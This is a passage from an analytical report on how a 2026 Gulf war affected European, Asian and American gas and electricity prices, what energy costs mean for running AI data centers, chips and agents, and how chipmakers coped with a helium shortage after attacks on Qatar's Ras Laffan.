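The Henry Hub average for 2026 overstates the price of American gas during the war because it includes a January winter storm that briefly pushed the price above $30. From June to August the price averaged $2.93, 6 percent lower than the previous summer, even though exceptional heat had increased demand for air conditioning, according to Enerdata's *US Henry Hub gas prices declined by 6% despite record summer heat* (2026). Estimates of the change since the war began vary with the dates. The Congressional Research Service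 found a 6 percent fall between February and May, while the IMF found a small rise by July. Both changes are tiny compared with those in Europe and Asia.

In November the EIA expected the Henry Hub natural gas price to average $2.87 through the winter, 36 percent less than last winter, partly because November had started warm. Its next outlook is due on 8 December.

### How gas prices become power prices

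A gas plant's heat rate is the amount of gas it burns to generate one megawatt-hour of electricity, which is what a 1-megawatt data center uses in an hour. The plant's fuel cost follows directly:

Fuel cost per megawatt-hour = gas price per MMBtu × heat rate

An efficient modern gas plant burns about 7 million Btu of gas per megawatt-hour of electricity. At the price on TTF, the European benchmark, that gas cost about $79 in February and $200 in October, an increase of about $121. Using JKM, the Asian benchmark, the increase is about $124. For Henry Hub, the US benchmark, the change in the annual average price lowers the fuel cost by about $1 per megawatt-hour.

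The price of gas matters even to customers whose electricity comes from a wind farm or a nuclear reactor. In most wholesale markets, the operator accepts the cheapest offers first and keeps going until it has enough electricity to meet demand. Every plant it accepts is paid the price offered by the last one. If that last plant burns gas, a rise in the price of gas also raises what wind farms and nuclear reactors are paid.

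But $121 is best treated as the most that more expensive gas added to the average European price. On a windy night or a sunny afternoon, the market may need little gas-fired power, and a cheaper source can set the price. Many large customers have also fixed the price of some of their electricity years ahead. The increase could still exceed $121 in some hours, because older plants burn more gas per megawatt-hour and prices can rise far above any plant's fuel costs when electricity is scarce.

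In *Warum ist Strom in Europa so teuer?* ("Why is electricity in Europe so expensive?"), Gandhi and Burger (2026) of Fraunhofer ISE, a German energy research institute, estimated how much gas prices affect the market price of electricity in Germany. A gas plant that is 50 percent efficient burns two megawatt-hours of gas for each megawatt-hour of electricity, so a €1 rise in the gas price adds €2 to its fuel cost. They estimated that the same €1 rise increased the market price of electricity by €1.90 when there was little wind and €1.10 when there was a lot. On those estimates, the rise in TTF would have added about $112 per megawatt-hour in calm weather and $65 in windy weather.

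### Europe paid for the shortage

Electricity for next-day delivery in Germany cost an average of €178 per megawatt-hour between 1 September and 23 November, up from €87 in the same period of 2025. Gandhi and Burger found increases in all 17 European price zones they studied, from €6 in Finland to more than €100 in France. France generates most of its electricity from nuclear power, but its price still rose from €48 to €167, almost to the German level.

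At the same time, Scandinavia's hydroelectric reservoirs were low, and eight European countries were getting less nuclear power than a year before. To separate the causes of the price increase, Gandhi and Burger built a statistical model from daily data going back to 2020, then divided the increase among the causes using Shapley values. This method adds the causes to the calculation in every possible order and averages the difference each one makes, so the result does not depend on the order.

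Gas was the largest cause in 16 of the 17 zones. In Germany it accounted for €70 to €86 of the €91 increase, depending on the version of the model, while low hydroelectric output added €5 to €18. In France, the shortage of nuclear power added €18. These figures are approximate. When Gandhi and Burger trained the model on data up to 2025 and tested it on 2026, its daily estimates for Germany were off by an average of €15.

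The timing also suggests that the war was a cause. Compared with the same month of 2025, gas made German electricity €19 cheaper in January, but €13 more expensive in March, €38 more in August and €71 more in October. The effect grew as winter approached and gas stocks stayed low. German storage averaged 58 percent full in the autumn, compared with 75 percent a year earlier. Some of that shortfall may have had other causes, so the war probably explains most, but not necessarily all, of the increase due to gas.

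Europe's average spot price in October was €175.37 per megawatt-hour, 70 percent higher than in July, according to the Warsaw Business Journal's *European electricity prices surge as winter begins* (2026). The highest daily prices came later, and weather was a major cause. On 9 November, with almost no wind, the German price for the day was €345.64. The energy analyst Alessandro Armenia, quoted in Brendel and Wertz's *Europe Power Prices Shoot Above €600 as Wind Collapses* (2026), said that expensive gas could not fully explain such prices, which also showed "a certain scarcity in the system." On 3 December the German daily average reached €558.05, the highest since autumn 2022. Enkhardt (2026), in *Dunkelflaute lässt Strompreis auf Höchstwert von 994,19 Euro pro Megawattstunde steigen*, reported that enough short-term storage, such as batteries, could have lowered the price considerably.

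A European data center's electricity cost depends on its contracts. If one in Frankfurt had fixed the price of 80 percent of its electricity before the war and bought the rest at the daily price, its average cost would have risen by about €18 per megawatt-hour this autumn instead of €91. But it will have to replace those contracts eventually, and prices for future delivery had already risen. In October, electricity for delivery throughout 2027 cost an average of €135.58 per megawatt-hour across Europe. The German price for 2027 had risen 65 percent since July, and the French price had more than doubled. Forward prices fell in November, according to the *Enervis PPA-Price-Tracker für Photovoltaik* (2026), so some of that increase may not last.

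Asia has no common electricity market like Europe's, so the JKM gas price is only an indirect guide to power costs there. A generator that bought its gas at that price in October would have paid about $124 more per megawatt-hour than in February. But many Asian utilities buy most of their LNG under long-term contracts that tie its price to oil, and some governments limit what utilities can charge. The war has almost certainly raised the cost of generating electricity in countries such as Japan and South Korea, but the increase for a data center there could be far smaller than $124 per megawatt-hour.

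### America's bills rose for other reasons

American businesses paid more for electricity in 2026. The average commercial price, which covers most data centers, was 14.47 cents per kilowatt-hour ($144.70 per megawatt-hour) in August, 4.3 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). That price includes delivery, and a large data center can often negotiate a lower rate.

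However, prices had been rising faster before the war. In February the commercial price was 14.37 cents, 10.7 percent higher than in February 2025, according to YCharts' *US Electric Utility Commercial Retail Price* (2026). Facilities Dive (2026) reported that the average price across all types of customer rose by 26.3 percent in Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, and by 21.9 percent in Ohio. The war began too late to have caused those increases.

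Retail electricity prices can take months to respond to fuel costs because state regulators approve many of them in advance. Wholesale prices respond much faster, and by August they showed little sign of a gas shock. Prices at the main eastern and central trading hubs were near their twelve-month lows, according to the EIA. They were at twelve-month highs in the West, where California's peak demand had also reached its highest level of the year. Gas prices were close to their twelve-month lows in most of the country.

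PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois and serves the data centers of northern Virginia, is the market that appears to support Olson most. Wholesale electricity there cost $116.53 per megawatt-hour in the first seven months of 2026, up 46.5 percent from $79.57 in the same months of 2025, according to *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets. The increase coincided with a major war in the Gulf, but the timing alone does not show that the war caused it.

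Most of that total pays for the electricity itself, but the price of this part fell early in the war. It averaged $155 in January, during Winter Storm Fern, and $82 in February. In March, the first full month of the war, it fell to $40, and it stayed between $44 and $51 from April to June. The full wholesale cost from March to June was $85 to $92, about the same as in the last four months of 2025.

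Prices rose again in July, when PJM's average electricity price was $102, compared with $59 a year earlier. But the weather was hotter than usual and energy use was well above average, according to PJM (2026). Henry Hub gas averaged only $2.93 that month, so expensive gas could not have been the reason.

Penalties for exceeding the limits on power lines caused 45 percent of the year-on-year rise in PJM's real-time electricity price between January and June, while gas caused about 21 percent. PJM's pricing system can add a penalty, normally set at $2,000 per megawatt-hour, when too much electricity has to flow through a line and no available plant can relieve it. Violations of the limits on PJM's 500-kilovolt lines, which have a particularly large effect on prices, occurred mainly during the January storm. Monitoring Analytics argued that PJM had triggered many of the penalties improperly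 by lowering the limits on its lines.

Data centers also raised prices through PJM's capacity market, which pays power plants to be available when the grid needs them. The more demand PJM expects, the more capacity it has to buy. Monitoring Analytics estimated that existing and expected data centers added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to wholesale costs in the first seven months of 2026, or 9 percent of the total. The war did not cause this increase, because PJM had set those capacity prices at auctions in July 2024 and July 2025.

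For comparison, Henry Hub gas would have to rise by about $1.50 per MMBtu, roughly half its summer price, to add $10.48 to the fuel cost of an efficient plant. The $10.48 excludes whatever data centers added to the price of electricity and transmission, so it understates the full cost of data center growth (Utility Dive, 2026).

These problems started before the war and will probably outlast it. PJM's total wholesale costs rose by 56 percent in 2025, to $80.5 billion. *Electricity costs in PJM climbed 56% in 2025* (E&E News, 2026) linked the increase to current and planned data centers. Data centers also accounted for nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from PJM's last four capacity auctions (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). In the latest auction, in July 2026, prices reached the legal maximum and PJM still fell further short of its reserve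 target (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*), a problem that cheaper gas would do little to fix.

### Diesel and on-site power

The war raised the price of diesel, which most data centers keep for backup generators that rarely run. If diesel rose by $2 a gallon, each megawatt-hour from a typical generator would cost about $140 more. But a data center that ran its generators only for 20 hours of testing a year would pay about 30 cents more per megawatt-hour, averaged over all its electricity.

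Diesel prices could affect data centers' costs more through the grid. Some power stations in the Northeast burn diesel when demand peaks and pipelines cannot bring in enough gas. Severin Borenstein, an energy economist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Soraghan that it was "partly luck" that the war had not raised American electricity prices by late March, because mild weather meant utilities had not needed those plants. New England also imports some LNG in winter, so it is more exposed than the rest of the country to world gas and oil prices. The EIA expects a mild winter across the northern states, but in a severe cold spell the war could still raise electricity prices.

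Data centers that generate their own electricity all year usually burn gas. In the United States, they have benefited from low gas prices. In Europe, they would be more exposed to gas prices than grid customers, because they have no wind or nuclear power to offset the cost. At the TTF price, gas for a small on-site plant with a heat rate of 9 would have cost about $155 more per megawatt-hour of electricity in October than in February.

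### Was the war driving up gas prices for American data centers?

Olson's statement that the war was "driving up prices" was correct for oil, and for gas in Europe and Asia, but wrong for the gas that supplies most American data centers. Five days after the column appeared, Soraghan reported that the Henry Hub gas price was steady at around $3. The average price that American power plants paid for gas then fell by 9 percent in the second and third quarters, according to the EIA.

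American gas might have been even cheaper without the war. Before it started, the LNG industry was worried about a worldwide glut, which might eventually have led American plants to export less and leave more gas at home. The war removed that risk by keeping foreign demand high. But it may also have pushed prices down by encouraging oil companies to drill wells that also produce gas. Both effects look small, because the export plants were full when the war began and the United States had more gas than it could easily use.

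This protection depends partly on the limit on exports, which is rising. The EIA expects LNG exports to grow from 15.1 billion cubic feet a day in 2025 to 17.6 billion in 2026 and 19 billion in 2027. On 1 December the government gave one large plant in Texas permission to export 15.45 percent more, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Approves Additional LNG Exports from Corpus Christi LNG* (2026). Plants under construction will almost double the country's export capacity by 2030, from about 18 billion to 35 billion cubic feet a day, Gas Processing News reported. The additional capacity equals about 16 percent of the gas the United States produced in 2025.

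Gas production should keep up with demand through 2027. The EIA expects it to grow by 4.6 billion cubic feet a day that year, more than the combined growth in exports and domestic use, and forecasts an average Henry Hub price of only $2.88. It also expects the price power plants pay for gas to fall by 19 percent. Energy Aspects similarly argued in *Henry Hub is waiting on new LNG terminals* (2026) that the Henry Hub price was unlikely to stay above $3.50 outside winter until new terminals opened, and it expected few to open before the second half of 2027.

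The risk is greater from 2028, when Energy Aspects expects LNG plants to take another 3.6 billion cubic feet of gas a day. If the new plants are still running at full capacity, they will add to demand for American gas, but a further jump in foreign prices will not increase exports much. If they have spare capacity, American and foreign prices will move together more closely, and another closure of the Strait of Hormuz could raise power costs in Virginia as well as in Germany. A Henry Hub price of $5 would raise an efficient gas-fired power plant's fuel cost by about $15 per megawatt-hour compared with its cost at the EIA's forecast price for 2027. That is about an eighth of what the rise in TTF added to the costs of an equally efficient plant in Europe.

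## How much does energy matter to the cost of running AI models?

Electricity makes up roughly 5 to 15 percent of the cost of owning and running an AI data center. The chips cost far more, so even a large rise in power prices changes the price of AI only slightly. A rise of 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, about the most that expensive gas added to the average European electricity price this autumn, would make an hour's use of a common AI chip cost around 5 percent more. The war barely affected gas prices in the United States, so it added almost nothing to costs there.

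### What the money buys

The research group Epoch AI estimates that a 1-gigawatt American data center filled with Nvidia's GB200 systems costs about $8.5 billion a year in total. It assumes that the computers draw 71 percent of their maximum power on average, that cooling and other overheads add 14 percent, and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The data center would then use about 7.1 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, which would cost $590 million, or 7 percent of the total. The electricity price dates from 2024, so its share of the total is probably a little higher now.

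The building costs about twice as much a year as the electricity. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimated that a 400-megawatt American data center costs about $4 billion before any hardware is installed, which implies $10 billion for a gigawatt. In Epoch AI's model, each dollar spent on facilities adds about 13 cents to annual costs, so the building would cost $1.3 billion a year, or 15 percent of the total. The 78 percent left after the building and electricity would go mostly on servers and networking, with some for maintenance, staff, taxes and land.

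Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, modeled the cost of Nvidia's newer GB300 chip. The model spreads the purchase price over four years and adds 50 percent for the rest of the system. It assumes that electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and that operations cost 25 cents an hour. The total works out at about $2.76 an hour for each chip in use:

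| Cost | Dollars per hour | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip | 1.57 | 57% |
| Rest of the system, such as servers and networking | 0.79 | 29% |
| Operations, such as staff and maintenance | 0.25 | 9% |
| Electricity, including cooling | 0.15 | 5% |

Foxconn, which assembles many of Nvidia's servers, expects a larger power bill than Epoch AI does. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reported that Foxconn's chairman estimates a data center using Nvidia's next generation of chips would spend $1.3 billion a year on power and lose six times as much as its hardware declines in value. Electricity would be 14 percent of those two costs combined. For a one-gigawatt data center running at full power all year, a $1.3 billion bill implies a price of about 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is almost twice the price Epoch AI used, which explains most of the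 difference between the two estimates.

About $32 billion of the $47 billion is for racks of servers, leaving roughly $15 billion for everything else. This fits an estimate by the research firm Bernstein, reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, that mechanical and electrical systems take close to a third of construction spending. Generators and turbines alone take about 6 percent, and cooling equipment about 4 percent. Equipment for supplying and backing up the power could therefore easily cost an owner more each year than the electricity.

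Electricity makes up a larger share of the cost once an owner has paid off the chips. Under Matsuoka's assumptions, an old H100, the Nvidia chip that many companies bought in 2023 and 2024, costs about 32 cents an hour to run, including 7 cents for electricity. If the price of electricity rose by 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, the running cost would rise by about a third. The owner would still have no reason to switch the chip off, because it rents for several dollars an hour.

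### What a rise in power prices adds to the rent

Suppose a chip rents for $3 an hour and, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs 12 cents an hour, or 4 percent of the rent. If the price of electricity rises by 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, the cost goes up by 18 cents an hour, or 6 percent of the rent.

The results are similar for real chips. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rated power by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking and cooling, so a 700-watt H100 needs about 1.75 kilowatts. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) tracked the rental prices that 75 cloud providers advertised up to early November. The table combines those prices with an electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. It assumes that every chip runs at full power, so it somewhat overstates the usual electricity cost.

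| Chip and rental | Rent per hour | Electricity now | Effect of a 12-cent rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (released in 2017) | $0.99 | 6 cents (6%) | 9 cents (9%) |
| A100 (2020) | $1.94 | 8 cents (4%) | 12 cents (6%) |
| H100 (2022), typical provider | $3.92 | 15 cents (4%) | 21 cents (5%) |
| H100 from Lium, a cheap provider | $1.79 | 15 cents (8%) | 21 cents (12%) |
| B200 (2024), typical provider | $7.99 | 21 cents (3%) | 30 cents (4%) |
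| B300, reserved in advance | $5.02 | 29 cents (6%) | 42 cents (8%) |

How much a rise in energy prices hurts a provider depends more on the rent it charges than on the age of its chips, because older chips also draw less power. A rise that would take 5 percent of a typical provider's revenue would take 12 percent from a company renting out H100s at $1.79 an hour.

These percentages are shares of the rent, which includes the owner's profit, so the effect is larger as a share of cost. In Epoch AI's model, another 12 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about $850 million, or 10 percent, to annual costs. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (April 2026) argued that a 10 to 20 percent increase in total costs could be enough to stop some planned data centers in Europe and Asia, although existing ones would almost certainly keep running.

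The autumn increase in Europe would barely reach that range if it lasted for years and a data center bought none of its electricity at a fixed price. But developers care about prices over the life of the building, and European forward prices had already started to fall in November. Epoch AI noted that developers can also build in the United States. So the war could plausibly move some new data centers away from Europe and Asia without raising the world price of computing very much.

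### Energy for a chat answer and for an agent's task

Published estimates of the energy used for one chatbot answer differ by a factor of about a hundred, mainly because researchers count different equipment and different tasks. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 estimates for chatbots and other AI systems and adjusted them to cover the AI chips, the rest of the server, and the data center's cooling and power losses. The adjusted figures leave out training, hardware manufacturing, and computers kept idle in case demand rises. Only 22 of the 134 estimates are direct measurements, and most of the rest are modeled.

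At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the energy would cost:

| Task | Energy in watt-hours (range) | Electricity cost | Effect of a 12-cent rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 (0.16–0.99) | 0.003 cents | 0.004 cents |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 (1.1–34) | 0.04 cents | 0.06 cents |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 (60–290) | 1.3 cents | 1.8 cents |
| One developer's coding agents for a day | 2,150 (1,200–5,900) | 18 cents | 26 cents |

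A dollar of electricity is enough for about 35,000 short chat answers but only about 80 agent tasks. Even so, 26 cents of electricity a day is trivial next to a developer's salary, so higher power prices would hardly discourage a business from using agents.

The chat figure is fairly reliable because five separate estimates for ordinary chatbots, including one Google measured in its own data centers, agree to within a factor of 1.8. Google's figure was 0.24 watt-hours for a typical prompt to its Gemini chatbot, including the energy used by idle machines, or 0.10 counting only the active chips. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives a higher 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot, but this includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

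The agent figures are much weaker because they combine two people's records of their own use with other people's estimates of energy per token (a word fragment that the model processes). An agent calls the model many times and rereads its earlier work at each step. Its energy use therefore depends heavily on how efficiently the system stores text it has already read, which no AI company publishes.

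In one of the two analyses, Simon Couch estimated the energy at 1,950 watt-hours per million tokens written, 390 per million tokens of new text read, and 39 per million tokens reread from storage. The electricity would cost about 16 cents, 3 cents and 0.3 cents respectively. *Position* (2026), a paper on energy use in inference, gathered measurements for smaller models with about 65 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). These models used about 3.5 joules per token on H100s, or nearly 1,000 watt-hours per million tokens. Compressing the model or its working memory cut this to about a third.

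The cost of running an AI model depends much more on how much work each chip does at once than on the price of electricity. Matsuoka cites a study in which the full cost of a million output tokens on the same type of H100 ranged from $0.21 to $15.25, depending on how many requests came in and how fully the chip was used. A laboratory can easily save more by keeping its chips busy than it would lose from a jump in power prices.

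The difference in energy use between chat and agents also helps explain why AI companies want so much electricity when each answer uses so little, a puzzle that Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* raised. Bahi calculated that a billion chat messages a day would need about 14 megawatts. If a billion people each used 20 short answers and 10 agent tasks a day, that would require 63 gigawatts, about as much as all the world's data centers are expected to use on average in 2026. John Q's *AI Electricity use* (2026) similarly found that AI currently needs little electricity, but that the growth needed to justify the companies' valuations was "staggering".

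### Is inference easier to manage than training?

Inference now appears to use more energy in total than training. Spencer and Singh, in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, an IEA report published this year, concluded that the balance had "already shifted decisively from training to inference." Olson described the energy load of inference as "much lower, more distributed and easier to manage" than that of training, and she is right about a single answer.

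Individual laboratories can still spend more on training than on running models. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for training and research in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on running its models for customers, so training and research took about 60 percent of the total. This is consistent with the IEA's view, which covered the whole industry, including companies that run models but don't train them.

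The balance between inference and training at Anthropic has probably changed since then. The $2.7 billion it spent on inference was 60 percent of its 2025 revenue. If inference still took 60 percent when revenue reached an annual rate of $47 billion in May, it would have cost about $28 billion a year, nearly seven times what Anthropic spent on training and research in 2025. This is only a rough illustration, because inference has almost certainly become cheaper relative to revenue and training budgets have grown. But when a laboratory's sales grow this fast, inference will soon be hard to treat as a small part of its computing.

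Postponing a new model might also save less than Olson implied. Ostrovsky reported that the final training run accounted for less than a quarter of research computing at OpenAI and two Chinese laboratories, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments and unreleased models. If the same was true of Anthropic, delaying a final run in 2025 would have cut its computing bill by at most 15 percent. To save much more, it would have had to stop a lot of its research.

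Olson's claim that inference is more distributed is better supported. A company can answer users from many data centers, while training usually needs thousands of closely connected chips in one place. However, Ostrovsky expects companies to link several data centers by fiber-optic cable for the largest training runs.

Training and using AI models both strain the grid. The IEA warned in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that both cause large, rapid swings in power demand, sometimes of more than half a data center's capacity within a second. But agents can often work while nobody is waiting for an answer, so a company could in principle delay some of their tasks until electricity is cheaper.

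Switching off AI chips when electricity is expensive would rarely save money. An H100 that earns $3.92 an hour and draws 1.75 kilowatts earns more than its electricity costs until the price reaches about $2.24 per kilowatt-hour. That is $2,240 per megawatt-hour, roughly twice the German peak of €994 in early December. A company might still switch off chips to prevent a blackout or because the grid operator pays it to, but high electricity prices alone give it little reason to pause training or inference.

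### Who pays when electricity costs more

A data center's first protection against higher prices is often its owner's contract with a power producer. According to Spencer and Singh, data center companies have agreed to buy renewable electricity equal to almost half of the sector's use. Many such contracts fix a price for ten years or more. But the contracted electricity doesn't fully match what data centers use, because some of the wind and solar farms are unfinished or in a different market from the data center, and their output doesn't follow its demand.

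If the owner pays more, the tenant's share of the increase depends on what it rents. In a typical lease of data center space, the tenant brings its own computers and pays for the electricity they use. A company renting cloud computers usually pays a single price that covers the chip, electricity and building. If that price is fixed for a year or more, the owner bears the increase until the contract ends. If the customer rents by the hour, the owner can raise the price almost at once but may lose customers.

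IONOS, a German cloud company, charges a flat $3,990 a month for a server with an H100 or H200 and promises to keep customers' data in the EU. If the server holds one chip and draws 1.75 kilowatts, a rise of 12 cents per kilowatt-hour in the price of electricity would cost IONOS about $150 a month, or 4 percent of what it charges. IONOS could absorb that for a while, and a customer that needs its data to stay in Europe might well accept a small price increase later.

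Electricity looks even less important in Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis. Matsuoka reported that Anthropic pays about $1.25 billion a month for roughly 300 megawatts and more than 200,000 chips. At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, running all 300 megawatts for a year would cost about $220 million, less than 2 percent of the $15 billion annual rent. Another 12 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about $315 million, or 2 percent of the rent, which xAI, the landlord, could easily absorb.

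The laboratory then has to decide whether to charge its own customers more. Suppose inference takes 60 percent of its revenue, as it did for Anthropic in 2025, and a 12-cent rise in power prices increases rents by 5 percent. The laboratory would need to raise its prices by about 3 percent to recover the cost, which would add 60 cents to a $20 monthly subscription. A laboratory competing for customers might prefer to accept a slightly lower profit.

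So Olson was right that laboratories are less directly exposed to energy prices than data center owners are. But the difference matters little when the whole increase is a few percent of the rent. It matters most for a small cloud company that has heavy debts, charges low rents and has no fixed-price electricity, because it might fail before it can renegotiate its contracts.

Some laboratories are also taking on electricity costs. TrendForce reported that OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge in March, along with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The companies promised to pay for the new power supply and grid upgrades that their data centers need, even if they use less electricity than planned. The pledge could raise their power costs for many years, but it is a response to the growth of data centers rather than to the war.

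### Rents rose for other reasons

AI chips became more expensive to rent after the war began. Tunguz (2026), a technology investor, reported that the rent for Nvidia's B200 rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 in late April. That $2.64 increase was more than twelve times the chip's entire electricity cost. Tunguz linked the increase to the release of new AI models, which raised demand for the chip.

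Rents for the H100 had started to rise earlier. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives the usual range for a one-year contract as $1.45 to $1.95 an hour in October 2025, $1.80 to $2.35 in February and $2.10 to $2.70 in April. H100s for immediate hire sold out in February. Between October and April, the midpoint of the range rose by 70 cents an hour, nearly five times the cost of an H100's electricity.

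None of these sources attributes a price rise to the war, and no large cloud company or laboratory seems to have publicly done so. A European provider could have added an energy surcharge to a private contract without attracting much notice. But the increases in published rents are much too large for electricity costs to explain.

A shortage of memory chips has probably done more to raise costs. Matsuoka reported that contract prices for DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, rose by about 90 percent between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Manufacturers had shifted production toward the fast memory that AI chips need, and memory now makes up 40 to 50 percent of the cost of an AI chip's parts. Every $5,000 that higher memory prices add to the price of a chip costs its owner about 14 cents an hour over four years, which is about the cost of powering an H100.

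How long the chips remain useful matters even more. Epoch AI's 1-gigawatt data center costs about $7 billion a year if they last seven years, but about $13 billion if they last only three. The $6 billion difference is about ten times the data center's annual electricity bill. A better chip from Nvidia is therefore a much bigger financial risk to an owner than a rise in the price of gas.

The energy needed for a given AI task is falling by a factor of at least ten a year, according to the IEA, and Google reported a 33-fold drop for a typical Gemini text prompt in the year to May 2025. A 12-cent rise would multiply an electricity price of 8.34 cents by about 2.4. At the IEA's rate, efficiency gains would offset that increase in less than five months for a user who kept asking for the same kind of answer.

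But most users don't keep doing the same tasks. A person who replaces one short chat answer with one agent task uses about 440 times as much energy, which would outweigh the 33-fold improvement. A laboratory's total electricity use can therefore keep rising even as each task uses less energy, and so can its losses if power prices go up.

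## Did the war disrupt the supply of AI chips?

As of early December, there was no sign that the war had disrupted the supply of AI chips. It had cut the world's supply of helium, which chip factories need, by about a third, and had threatened the supply of gas that Taiwan burns to make electricity. But TSMC, which makes nearly all of Nvidia's advanced chips in Taiwan, had 30 percent more revenue in the third quarter than in the first, and Nvidia's sales doubled in a year. AI chips were scarce mainly because customers wanted more than TSMC could make.

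### Why chip factories need helium

Many of the machines that etch and coat silicon wafers, the discs that manufacturers cut into chips, work in a near vacuum, where heat has few ways to escape. Helium conducts heat very well and doesn't react with the materials on the wafer, so manufacturers run it behind the wafer to carry the heat away before it does damage. Neon doesn't react either, but it might cost 10,000 times as much, the physicist Moses Chan said in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026).

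Almost all helium is a by-product of natural gas. When a plant chills gas to make LNG, the helium stays gaseous and the operator can collect it. Gas plants earn so much less from helium than from LNG that even a very high helium price gives them little reason to process more gas. According to Trivium China's *Beyond export controls*, no major exporter, except possibly Russia, could raise its output much in the short term.

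Helium is also hard to store. It boils at about -269°C, lower than any other substance, so exporters ship it as a liquid in heavily insulated containers. These typically keep it cold for about six weeks before it starts to escape. Storing a lot of helium for longer usually requires an underground salt cavern, and very few of those exist.

### What happened at Ras Laffan

Qatar produced 63 million cubic meters of helium in 2025, a third of the world total (Aris, 2026, *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry*). On 2 March, Iranian drones attacked Ras Laffan, the industrial city where Qatar makes its LNG, and the state company QatarEnergy stopped production. Satellite images suggested that the main gas plant was undamaged, so Qatar might have restarted the plant within weeks if ships had been able to leave the Gulf.

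Qatar's energy minister, Saad al-Kaabi, said a second attack, on 18 March, had knocked out 17 percent of the country's LNG export capacity and that repairs would take three to five years. According to Trivium China, the strikes reportedly damaged equipment that made about 14 percent of Qatar's helium. That is about 9 million cubic meters a year, or less than 5 percent of world supply. Most of the missing helium could therefore return fairly soon after the strait reopens.

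QatarEnergy stopped all helium production at Ras Laffan on 2 March, so Olson understated the loss when she wrote on 25 March that a drone attack had "crimped" production there. In late June, Qatar was sending empty LNG tankers back through the strait to prepare for new exports, but the ceasefire collapsed on 8 July. Iran's closure of the strait was still severely limiting Qatar's helium exports in late October, according to *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026).

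### How chipmakers kept their helium

Early in the war, Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* warned that the shortage would affect chip factories within weeks. Taiwan looked especially vulnerable because it relied on Qatar for rare gases, the group that includes helium, more than any other major buyer did. Qatar supplied nearly 88 percent of Taiwan's rare gas imports in 2025, up from 46 percent in 2021, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*.

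South Korea mattered too, because its factories make much of the memory that goes into AI chips. Its government began reviewing supplies of 14 kinds of chipmaking material and equipment that came largely from the Middle East, Tom's Hardware reported. One was bromine, and 90 percent of South Korea's bromine imports came from Israel. But the memory maker SK Hynix said in March that it had several sources of helium and enough in stock, and that there was "almost no chance" the shortage would affect it.

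SK Hynix had an interest in calming its customers, but by summer its statement looked right. In late June, Petroni and Orru reported in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers* that the feared helium shortage at chip factories had not happened. TSMC expected no significant impact, and the European chipmakers Infineon and STMicroelectronics said they had kept producing normally.

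Chipmakers buy helium under long-term contracts, which helped, but suppliers can't deliver gas they don't have. Chipmakers' bigger advantage was being able to pay more than almost any other buyer. Andrei Quinn-Barabanov, a supply chain specialist at Moody's, told Petroni and Orru that chip companies had "almost no sensitivity to high helium prices." Spot prices more than doubled early in the war. If helium cost a chipmaker 50 cents for every $100 of sales, a tripling of the price would add $1 to its costs. That would lower a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of production, from 66 percent to 65 percent.

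Chip companies also use only about a quarter of the world's helium, or about 48 million of 190 million cubic meters in 2025. Without Qatar, the world would still produce about 127 million cubic meters a year, more than two and a half times what chipmakers need. Chip factories can therefore run normally during a severe helium shortage. But if chipmakers kept buying as much as before and nobody drew on stored helium, all other users together would have to get by with 44 percent less. These users include research laboratories, sellers of party balloons and hospitals, which need liquid helium for MRI scanners.

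Stored helium made the adjustment easier. Quinn-Barabanov said existing caverns held more helium than the chip industry uses in a year. The gas supplier Air Products drew on its cavern in Beaumont, Texas, to serve customers while Qatar's exports were down. Its rival Linde had opened a cavern there in 2025 that can hold more than 3 billion cubic feet (about 85 million cubic meters), which is more than Qatar produces in a year.

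American exports filled much of the gap in Asia. By July the United States had become the largest source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to Wang (2026). It was already the biggest helium producer, with 81 million cubic meters in 2025, Fortune (2026) reported. In March, Fortune quoted a prediction that the first months would probably be the worst, while suppliers changed their routes and moved their containers.

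Governments were more worried about helium supplies. Russia restricted helium exports in April, and China banned them temporarily on 10 July. *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the ban as a sign that Beijing did not expect the risk to supplies to ease quickly. On 23 October the US Department of Energy added helium to its list of critical materials, which makes more federal financing available to producers. The US government had finished selling its own helium reserve two years earlier.

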